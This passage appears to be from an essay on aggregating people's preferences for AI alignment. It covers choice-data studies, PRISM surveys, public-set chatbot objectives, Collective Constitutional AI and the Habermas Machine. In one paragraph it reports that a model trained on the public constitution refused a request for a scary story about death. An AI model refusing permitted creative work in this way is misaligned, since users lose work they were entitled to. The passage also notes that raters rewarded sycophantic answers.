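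Leaving weights unstated can also lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose the town council refuses to close one clinic, even though closing it would avert 0.7 deaths, but closes a similar clinic in another district to avert 0.3. Reversing both decisions would avert 0.4 more deaths with the same number of closures. The council could have noticed this if it had written down how many averted deaths would justify a closure, but it probably would not notice if it decided each case separately.

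A defender of common interests can answer that adding up preferences also harms some people. The total may favour burdening the same forty residents in decision after decision, and a rise in the town's average does not help them. Adding up also requires deciding how much one person's dread of inspections counts against another's risk of death. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns against letting a small group set such weights for everyone. A welfare floor is a compromise that keeps the sum but limits what any one person can lose.

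For a single decision with a small burden, the aggregationist has the better argument. The residents all want to prevent deaths, and a somewhat longer journey is a weak reason to let more people die, especially if the town can pay for a bus. The argument is weaker when the burden is severe or keeps falling on the same people. It fails for residents who would refuse inspectors no matter how many lives that would save, because a designer who gives their objection a finite weight has overruled them without saying so.

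## Surveys and choice data: how far people share ends

The example so far assumes that all the town's residents want the health system to prevent deaths. In a real community, someone has to find out what people want, usually by surveying them or studying their choices. The evidence suggests that people often share the same ends but weigh them differently. Few studies can separate disagreements about ends from differences in people's predictions.

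### Four sets of choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their theory of a model's impact to four datasets of choices between two options. In one, people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney transplant. In another, people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose which of two recipients should get donated food. The other two were the Moral Machine, with its driverless-car dilemmas, and Community Alignment, in which people in five countries compared answers from language models.

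Each option had a list of features. For a kidney patient, these were the years of life a transplant would add, the years already spent waiting, the hours the patient could work each week after the transplant, the number of elderly dependents and the patient's level of obesity. A Moral Machine option was a group drawn from 20 character types. Community Alignment's options were passages of text, which Wojtowicz and colleagues converted into scores on 15 interpretable dimensions.

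They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate that person's weights on the features. The sign of a weight shows whether a feature attracts or repels that person, and its size shows how strongly. They tested the fit by predicting choices they had held back.

| Data | People tested | Average choices per person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 87.8% |
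| 412 Food Rescue | 19 | 45 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 69 | 60.1% |
| Community Alignment | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% |

In the kidney and food-rescue data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counted for or against an option but differed in how much it counted. In the Moral Machine and Community Alignment data, many people disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against an option.

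People can agree on what counts in a patient's favour without sharing an end, because they may disagree on how much each factor counts. Suppose two people both favour patients who would gain more years of life and patients who have waited longer. One patient would gain 20 years and has waited one, and another would gain 10 and has waited seven. One person counts a year of waiting the same as a year of life, scores the patients 21 and 17, and picks the first patient. The other counts a year of waiting double, scores them 22 and 24, and picks the second. No trial would settle their disagreement, because they already accept the same facts.

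People who agree on direction can therefore split quite evenly on particular cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues' measure of the average majority margin is 0.66 for the kidney data, 0.60 for Community Alignment, 0.52 for 412 Food Rescue and 0.41 for the Moral Machine. 412 Food Rescue's stakeholders were more divided over individual choices than Community Alignment's annotators, although they agreed more about which features were good. Letting a randomly drawn person decide also lost more welfare where margins were narrower. It lost 15.7% of the best possible total welfare in the kidney data and 41.8% in the Moral Machine. With Community Alignment, even the model with the highest total welfare left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have.

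The Moral Machine result calls for caution because the individual models fit people's choices poorly. Their log loss, which measures how badly a model's probabilities fit the actual choices, was 1.005, worse than the 0.69 scored by a model that assigns 50% to every choice. Errors this large can make people appear to disagree when they don't. If everyone's true weight on a feature were 0.5 and the estimates had a standard error of 1, about 31% of people would appear to dislike it. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole contrast with the food-rescue data, which contain even fewer choices per person and still show a shared direction.

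Disagreement also depends on which options people see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that when they sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none stressing economic and physical security. They therefore built Community Alignment by asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values". People's choices among these answers can reveal disagreement that ordinary sets may hide, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would arise in everyday use. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues found a substantial spread of values within each of the five countries, though preferences clustered around the balanced answers.

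The 15 dimensions add another layer of interpretation. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which describes a method for learning preferences on named dimensions, warns that dimensions a language model discovers may inherit that model's biases.

### Beliefs inside the weights

The kidney study comes closest to isolating ends because it tells people how many years each patient would gain. Even there, a fitted weight can reflect a prediction. One respondent may give obese patients lower priority because she expects their transplants to fail more often, despite the stated gain in years. Another may expect no difference but hold the patients partly responsible for their illness. If both lower the patients' priority by the same amount, their choices and fitted weights will be identical. Evidence about transplant failure could change the first respondent's mind but not the second's.

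The same problem affects choices between policies. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Ann and Bob compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to each of them in one state of the world and −70 in the other. Ann gives the good state a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.3, so they value the reform at −10 and −40. Both reject it, so an observer who sees only their votes cannot tell that their probabilities differ.

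Knowing how strongly they feel would not be enough either. Suppose Carol gives the good state a probability of 0.8 but would lose 170 in the bad one. She values the reform at 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 170 = −10, exactly as Ann does. If they learned that the good state was certain, both would support the reform, but if they learned that its probability was 0.75, only Ann would. To tell them apart, an observer would need their forecasts, or choices that reveal them, such as bets.

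### One word for several standards

Asking people what they want avoids some of this, but they may use the same word for different things. For PRISM, a public dataset collected in 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how an AI system should behave and then rated answers from 21 language models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the descriptions for the values they mentioned. They found that 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness and that less than a quarter asked for any other single value.

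The 49% doesn't mean that the other half were indifferent to truth, since the descriptions averaged 40 words and reflect what came to mind first. Nobody asked for an untruthful system. When asked directly, respondents rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 89.6 for helpfulness and 86.8 for fluency (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*). Direct questions probably overstate agreement, because respondents can call everything important without giving anything up.

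Most people who asked for truthfulness only used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more had different standards. Some wanted the system to present every side and let them decide, and others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts. A smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. Some rejected "political correctness" or wanted the system to include unpopular claims, which could conflict with deferring to experts. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all of these standards.

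Some of these differences may be about means. Two people can both want accurate beliefs while one expects experts to be right more often and the other suspects them of bias. A record of past expert forecasts might bring them closer. But someone who wants to hear every side may value making up their own mind, even if that leads to more errors. Readers can rarely tell from the written answers whether a difference is about means or ends.

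On other questions, people wanted opposite things. Of the 15% who mentioned how human-like a system should be, 57% wanted it to behave like a person, 33% did not, and the rest were mixed. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. These percentages are approximate because the coding required judgment. Two human coders agreed only moderately on the same sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

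Chen and colleagues compared what PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated answers. Participants who prioritized an attribute tended to prefer answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it. Features the survey did not cover, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as those measures. Raters who sincerely want facts may therefore still be rewarding answers that look factual to them.

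A follow-up experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found that people reward many of the same things. In it, 530 returning PRISM participants compared four models without knowing which was which. After the opening prompt, they favoured a model fine-tuned on their own earlier ratings in 31.8% of trials and one fine-tuned on everyone's ratings in 28.5%. This small gap could suggest that people share ends, but it could also mean that little can be learned about a person from a few conversations. Some of what participants rewarded would make a poor end anyway, since they preferred longer answers and, at equal length, rated more sycophantic ones higher.

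### Whether people hold the preferences they report

Anyone who builds an objective from people's answers also assumes that those people would answer the same way again. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions from nearly two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. Seeing the old text may have encouraged them to endorse it, and 47% edited it, mostly lightly. Their judgments of particular conversations were less consistent. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance.

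*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looks for cases in which people contradicted themselves. In 20% of 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same PRISM participant, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper also examines 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but the ratings differed. It classifies 57% of these as non-attitudes, where the person has no real opinion, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. These two percentages describe only the contradictions, not PRISM ratings in general.

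People's answers also depend on wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person rated instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another. Between prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful. The scale itself may partly explain why consistent annotators gave higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for contradiction. The paper leaves open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

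Moral choices about concrete cases are steadier. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same kidney allocation cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on controversial cases.

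In one controversial case, participants chose between an obese patient who would gain 20 years of life and an underweight patient who would gain 10, had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. The answers split 53 to 47, yet participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. If they had all answered at random, the figure would have been about 60%. So most of the split came from people who consistently disagreed with one another, and since everyone had the same description of the patients, much of their disagreement was probably about what mattered.

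*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed 404 people through three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern. A designer should presumably follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by tiredness, but the researchers point out that one cannot tell from choices alone which has happened.

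*HorizonBench* (2026) describes a dataset covering a wider range of preferences. In seven surveys, 160 people rated the same 52 items and forecast their own future ratings. However, 87% of them reported working in data annotation or AI training, so they may not resemble the public.

### When several answers are acceptable

Forced choices can make people seem further apart than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants assessed answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants judged each answer separately as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. For example, people may accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when the larger federation was formed, as the year of Malaysia's independence. A system that keeps only the most popular answer discards the other one.

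The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-backed answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some discarded answers reflected coherent local views. The result still matters for a community that has to choose one option, because a vote for one option doesn't show whether the voter would accept the other. In the town's sixty-forty vote, all hundred residents might find both methods acceptable, or forty might find A intolerable.

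### Measuring goals and policies separately

Economists have tested Friedman's claim that disputes over policy come mainly from different predictions. In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading US research universities. The specialists gave their opinions on policy proposals, estimated the relevant economic quantities, and answered questions about their values, such as how to trade efficiency against equity. Their positions on policy were more closely related to their values than to their estimates.

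This counts against Friedman, at least for these specialists, but a correlation is not conclusive. An economist's values may affect which estimates seem credible, as Friedman warned. The estimates may also be a poor measure of what the economists believed. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba noted in an earlier version of the paper, *Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), that respondents seemed more confident than the wide variation between their estimates would justify. A single number that captures someone's beliefs badly will also predict their policy views badly, even when those beliefs shape the views.

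A deliberative poll can show what happens when people's beliefs change. In September 2021, Stanford's *America in One Room* had a national sample of 962 people discuss how the United States might reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions. It also had a control group of similar size. Before the discussions, 35% of Republicans and 92% of Democrats thought that human emissions were raising temperatures, as Persuasion's *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?* reports. Afterwards, 54% and 94% did, according to Tyson and Mendonca (2021), and agreement in the whole sample had risen from 67% to 76%.

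The gap between the parties on this factual question therefore fell from 57 points to 40. Republican support for reaching net zero rose by a similar amount, and the parties also moved closer together on many specific energy policies. One would expect this if part of the policy dispute rested on different beliefs about the climate. But the participants also heard one another's concerns and values, so the change in beliefs may not have caused the change in policy views.

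The poll also shows how easily a means can be mistaken for an end. Participants judged whether the world needs to reach net zero *in order to* halt rising temperatures, so the statement treats net zero as a means. Someone could reject that statement while caring just as much about the climate. Wording likewise limits what can be inferred from high support for a goal, such as the 96% that Konya and colleagues report for their objectives.

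### Telling the three disputes apart

Advice on annotation often depends on whether a question has a correct answer. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend resolving disagreement about observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, and preserving it where people must draw on their own beliefs and experiences. The choice between methods A and B can involve both kinds of disagreement, and the designs in these studies separate them to different degrees.

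| Design | Dispute over predictions | Dispute over the method itself | Dispute over what the end is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between methods or answers | Cannot separate it | Cannot separate it | Cannot separate it |
| Choices between cases with stated outcomes | Reduces it, if people accept the stated facts | Shows it only if the method is one of the features | Shows how people trade one outcome against another |
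| Open questions about goals | Rarely shows it | Shows it if people happen to mention it | Shows it when people explain their terms |
| Repeated questions | Shows changes but not whether new information caused them | Shows whether an objection lasts | Shows whether the weights last |
| Separate questions on forecasts, values and policies | Measures it directly | Shows it only if the survey asks | Shows it if the questions force trade-offs |
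| Polls before and after deliberation | Suggests how much better information would settle | May change it too | May change it too |

The town could do better by adding a few follow-up questions to the survey. Three residents who vote for B for different reasons would give different answers if the town asked them first to assume the same facts and then to assume there were no inspections.

| Question | Thinks A is useless | Resents inspections | Counts years of life |
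|---|---|---|---|
| Which method do you prefer? | B | B | B |
| If A averted ten deaths and B eight, which would you prefer? | A | B | B |
| What if A also needed no inspections? | A | A | B |

These questions could also identify the resident who hates inspections and has convinced himself that they don't work. If he still chooses B when told to assume that A works, his forecast was not his only reason. The method fails if people ignore the assumption and answer from their own forecasts, so the survey should also ask for their forecasts. It should repeat the questions too, because the kidney respondents departed from their usual answer to a controversial case about one time in seven.

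## Experiments in which a public sets the objective

Some researchers have gone beyond surveys and let members of the public write or approve the text that developers use to train or judge an AI system. Konya and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the town's problem. They asked the public only about outcomes and values and left the choice of means to experts.

### Public objectives and expert rules

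The experiment was about chatbots' answers to mental-health questions in three domains: requests for information, non-urgent problems, and high-risk cases such as a user in danger of self-harm. About 600 US adults and seven mental-health experts set the objectives in four steps.

1. *Generate.* About 300 people discussed online what a chatbot's answers might lead to. They submitted more than 1,000 statements about outcomes to achieve, outcomes to avoid and values to respect. About ten people voted on each statement, and a statistical model predicted how the others would have voted. The language model GPT-4 turned the statements with the broadest support into draft objectives.
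2. *Refine.* The experts rewrote the drafts in a workshop of up to two hours.
3. *Vote.* In a second dialogue, about 300 people voted on each objective and on the whole set, and ranked the objectives.
4. *Ratify.* The researchers kept an objective if more than 75% of voters supported it, and more than 66% in the demographic group that liked it least.

The second condition in the last step is a form of *bridging*, which favours proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree. An objective with 90% support overall would fail if only 60% of one religious group supported it. The first step used a similar test, with a threshold of about 50% in every group. Konya and colleagues call the final thresholds somewhat arbitrary.

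Between 96% and 98% of voters supported the final set of objectives for their domain, as did 92% to 96% of the least supportive group. The sample was unusually keen on AI, with only 19% more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a national survey. This probably matters little here, because the researchers also compared people by how excited they were about AI, and support was at least 92% in every group.

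### Scoring a reply

The experts then helped write between 9 and 27 rules for each domain. For example, one objective for high-risk cases is that the user avoids impulsive actions. Under a matching rule, the chatbot should not offer unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as leaving a partner. The weight w_r of each rule r is the average share of experts expecting it to help minus the share expecting it to hurt.

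To score a reply y to a prompt x, a second language model grades how well the reply follows each applicable rule. The grade g_r(x,y) runs from −1 for breaking the rule to 1 for following it. The score is the weighted average

R(x,y) = Σ_r w_r g_r(x,y) / Σ_r w_r

Suppose three rules have weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and a reply follows the first completely (1), partly follows the second (0.5) and breaks the third (−1). Its score is (0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.5. Without the weights it would be 0.17.

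Mental-health experts also rated 65 replies directly against the objectives, and their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.84. A reply that the experts rated positively had a higher score than one they rated negatively about 96% of the time. Dropping the weights lowered the correlation only to 0.83, so the experts' estimates of how much each rule would help made little difference once the rules were written.

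An automatic score can therefore stand in for an expert's opinion of a reply, at least in this small sample. But nobody followed users to see whether the replies helped them. If the experts shared a mistaken theory of what helps people in a crisis, the rules and the ratings would both contain the mistake, and the correlation could still be high.

Before estimating each rule's effects, the experts had also said whether they personally supported it, and afterwards they had said how important they thought it was. Konya and colleagues compared these answers with each rule's usefulness, which they measured by how closely the rule's contribution to the score tracked the ratings of the 65 replies.

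| Experts' answer about a rule | Information | Non-urgent | High-risk | Average correlation with usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal support | −0.31 | 0.08 | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| Estimated effect on the objectives | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Importance, asked afterwards | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

On average, the rules that experts liked were slightly less useful than the others, while experts' estimates of a rule's effects weakly predicted its usefulness. All the correlations rest on a few dozen rules at most, and in high-risk cases the estimates did not predict usefulness at all. Still, the pattern suggests that designers should ask experts what a rule will do before asking whether they approve of it, since experts too can confuse what they want with what they predict.

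### The comparison with an earlier policy

Konya and three of the same co-authors published an earlier process in 2023. It produced a policy for how chatbots should handle mental health, and 76% of the US public supported that policy. Konya and colleagues suspect that the newer objectives got about 20 points more support because people no longer had to agree on what would work.

The comparison can't establish this because the votes were on different texts from different processes, and nobody randomly assigned people to vote on one or the other. An objective is also usually less specific than a policy, so people have less to object to even if they make identical predictions.

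A controlled test would split one sample into three groups. The first would vote on the objectives, the second on the experts' rules, and the third on the same rules with the experts' forecasts of their effects. If support in the third group rose most of the way to the level in the first, mistaken or conflicting predictions would probably explain the gap between the first two groups. If it stayed near the second group's level, people probably objected to the rules themselves or did not believe the experts.

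### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In the best-known earlier experiment, run in 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a language model. In constitutional AI, the model learns partly from another model's judgment of which of two answers better fits a principle, so the principles partly replace the human comparisons used in ordinary reward learning. The experiment did not try to separate ends from means.

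*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and added their own. The participants used Polis, an online platform that groups voters by their patterns of agreement. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not meet.

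The software found two opinion groups. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement, so that strong opposition in either group would give it a low score. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers chose this cutoff only so that the public's constitution would match the number of ideas in the one Anthropic was then using, which let them compare models trained on the two constitutions.

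The statements that passed became 75 principles, which shared roughly half their concepts with Anthropic's list. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test for social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories.

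The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on a public's principles without making it less capable, but it did not measure whether the model followed those principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow individual principles.

The public's constitution includes a principle that the model should prefer the "least scary" answer, and in one published example the model trained on it refused a user's request for a scary story about death. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution, which had no such principle, wrote the story. Some of the people who agreed that an AI should not be scary may have been thinking of threatening machines, and would have been happy for it to write horror fiction.

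### Agreement or vague wording

High support for a principle means little if people would apply it differently. Some of the 75 principles, such as choosing the answer that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable", have hardly any content. Konya and colleagues make the same complaint about one that favours the answer with the most good qualities. Whoever applies such a principle has to decide what counts as worthwhile, acceptable or good, and in constitutional AI another model does this.

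*Agora* (2026) describes a system that teaches people to find consensus and scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity. Its example of a popular but poor statement is "the wage should be fair", which is ambiguous in the same way as Friedman's "living wage". Researchers have also begun working on direct measures of ambiguity, as in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).

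The objectives for mental-health chatbots are more concrete but still leave a lot open. One is that a user in a high-risk situation should take "appropriate positive action" to make it less urgent. Suppose one voter thinks a chatbot should tell everyone in danger to call the emergency services, and another thinks it should first suggest calling a friend. Both can support the objective. If they differ only over which advice will keep more people alive, the wording is adequate, because it states the end they share and leaves the choice of advice to be decided by evidence. But the second voter may care more about sparing people an unwanted visit from the police, even at some risk to their lives. The wording then hides a disagreement about ends, and the experts who write the rules will settle it, perhaps without noticing.

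People also support a principle more readily when it doesn't require them to give anything up. The public's constitution favours answers that encourage the common good. But when Huang and colleagues' participants voted, the two opinion groups did not agree on whether an AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, or on the opposite statement, which put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both statements to start the discussion, and neither made it into the constitution. A community may therefore appear to agree on its objective because the selection rule has removed the questions that divide it.

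Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for shared objectives and left conflicting ones to future work. Their participants ranked the objectives by priority, but the score for a reply does not use the rankings. Huang and colleagues likewise left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

Despite these gaps, the near-unanimity is good evidence about which outcomes count for or against a reply, though much weaker evidence about how much each should count. For example, a chatbot that left users with harmful stereotypes about mental illness would violate an objective that nearly everyone supports. The participants in the constitutional experiment rejected some statements, including one that an AI should be an ordained minister, so people do not simply agree to everything.

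A developer could find out more by giving people a choice between replies with stated effects. Of every 100 users, one reply might reassure 80 but leave ten with a false belief about their condition, while another might reassure 60 and mislead two. Anyone who supports both reassurance and accuracy would have to say how they trade one for the other. If people who had endorsed the same objectives split evenly over such choices, the developer could not tell from their agreement alone which reply the chatbot should give.

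### Statements that a group will endorse

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find common ground within small groups instead of collecting votes from a large sample. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

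Typically, five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings so that near-identical drafts do not split the vote. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions that respond to the criticism.

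In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator. These mediators had training but were not professionals, and they could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

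The discussions also changed people's positions. The researchers measured a group's agreement by the gap between the shares for and against a proposal, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of experiments, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have contributed to the increase.

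Minorities had a fair amount of influence on the text. In groups that began divided, the minority averaged 29% of the members. In an analysis of the wording, its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But people's own positions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

The experiments did not test whether people converge on the right answer, which matters for a community with a factual dispute. The system has no way to check facts. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, the organisers left out the usual expert testimony, and support for raising the minimum wage still rose from 77% to 85%. Friedman thought this question depended on how many people would lose their jobs, and the participants had no new evidence about that except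 what they told one another. If such a discussion persuaded the forty residents who favour method B to favour method A, the town's agreement score would rise to 100 points whether or not A prevented more deaths.

Tessler and colleagues also point out that people may endorse a statement because they think it describes the disagreement fairly, even if it doesn't match their own view. Such a statement can be useful as a record of the debate, but it may not contain an objective that a system could pursue. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that in very large groups the search for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements". They suggest seating a thousand residents at a hundred virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages. Participants could check the statement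 at every stage, which would make it easier to see where a view had dropped out. But a view held by one person at each table could still disappear in the first round.

### Critics and successors

Later work has mostly criticised the Habermas Machine or built different systems instead of repeating its experiments. The closest test of a similar idea is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities, some with a language model as facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but participants clearly preferred having one. A live facilitator does a different job from a system that drafts statements, so this is not a failed replication. The result shows that people can like a process that does not measurably increase their agreement, so developers should be careful about treating satisfaction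 as a sign of agreement.

Other critics doubt that consensus is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that deliberation depends on. Members of the original groups never spoke to each other directly, which protected them from social pressure but gave them no chance to build trust.

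*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that collective constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because a statement needed high support in both opinion groups. But the majority can still overrule people who object for a reason that few others share, since they will not form a group of their own. If they make up 5% of each group and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily, however badly it affects them.

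Some newer systems show where people disagree. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) selects a set of statements to represent different parts of a population. It instructs the language model to express a single clear stance in great detail and not to list several viewpoints, which should reduce vagueness. The town's council would learn from such a set that one group distrusts inspections and another doubts that they work, but would still have to choose a method.

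People have little time to read and respond as a discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. A representative could take part in far more discussions than any resident, but it would have to predict what its resident would say after hearing a new argument. If residents would change their minds about a forecast in ways their representatives do not anticipate, the final statement will misrepresent them.

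### What developers do with public input

In 2023, OpenAI ran a larger programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. Each pilot had to involve at least 500 people. One of these projects produced the policy process that won 76% support. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the ten reports and contacted several of the teams.

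They found that most of the projects were variations on Polis. A representative sample of people proposed and voted on general principles, and an algorithm picked out those with broad support. OpenAI encouraged this by asking for methods that could scale up and, according to one team, by preferring statements about what an AI should or should not do.

A team from the Meaning Alignment Institute had a chatbot repeatedly ask people why they favoured a course of action until they reached an underlying value. This resembles separating ends from means, and the team reported that people with different politics shared the values. But Moats and Ganguly wonder how a value such as respect for the wisdom of elders could guide a chatbot's everyday answers.

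Case Law for AI, a University of Washington project, used specific cases instead of principles. Participants chose between replies to a particular request, for example from a user whose guest will not leave their apartment, and the researchers varied details such as the state or how long the guest had stayed. These choices are much less vague than principles, but they bring back the problem of mixed judgments, because a participant may prefer a reply only because they expect it to get the guest out peacefully.

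Moats and Ganguly describe a concern that a vote on principles can miss. They held an informal discussion with teachers in Kolkata and had them use ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about culturally foreign examples. One teacher instead worried that students would learn to predict the questions if teachers across the country got similar ones from the same model. The concern came up only because the teachers had tried the system on their own work, so a developer who asks people for objectives before they have used a system may get an incomplete list.

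The results of OpenAI's programme were not binding. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation Popvox, who called exercises with nothing at stake "market research". Many of the teams enjoyed their freedom but suspected that OpenAI was not very interested in the outcome. When the review appeared in May 2025, the company had invited some of the teams to collaborate but had not clearly explained how it would use public input. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study had more direct influence, since the researchers used their principles to train a model, although an experimental one. The public could not require the developer to change a product in either case.

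### How people judge a compromise

When members' interests conflict, a developer could also ask the public which *rule* should combine them. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to act as a manager choosing one drink for two guests, and showed them how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one example, the options work out as follows.

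| Drink | Guests' enjoyment | Total | Less happy guest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Fourth | 2 and 12 | 14 | 2 | 10 |

Someone who wants to maximize total happiness picks the third drink, and someone who wants to maximize the happiness of the less happy guest picks the second. The first drink leaves the smallest gap between the guests, and the fourth makes one guest happiest. Over many such choices, concern for the less happy guest explained people's decisions best, though the total and the gap also had some influence. Participants gave more weight to the total when they learned they would play in the task themselves.

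Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum of the groups' benefits with their product, called the *Nash product*. They treat the product as a simple version of contractualism because it comes from a theory of bargaining. Participants imagined a local health department asking for their opinion on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. In one case, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts.

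| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum, and the third has the highest product. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so the first $50 a group gains counts for much more than the next $50.

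Where the two rules disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product. Many people seem to have needed the charts to understand the task. Without them, only 42% of answers matched the best proposal even when both rules agreed on it, and guessing would have achieved 33%. The product also did better than rules that looked only at the worst-off group or subtracted a penalty for inequality.

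The two experiments had different results on how much priority the worst-off should get, and Moore and colleagues cite other work in which people preferred the highest total to the best outcome for the worst-off. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference. Moore and colleagues asked for the "best compromise", which arguably invites people to choose something balanced, while Gates and colleagues asked what the manager should do. Also, all of Moore and colleagues' participants were from the United States.

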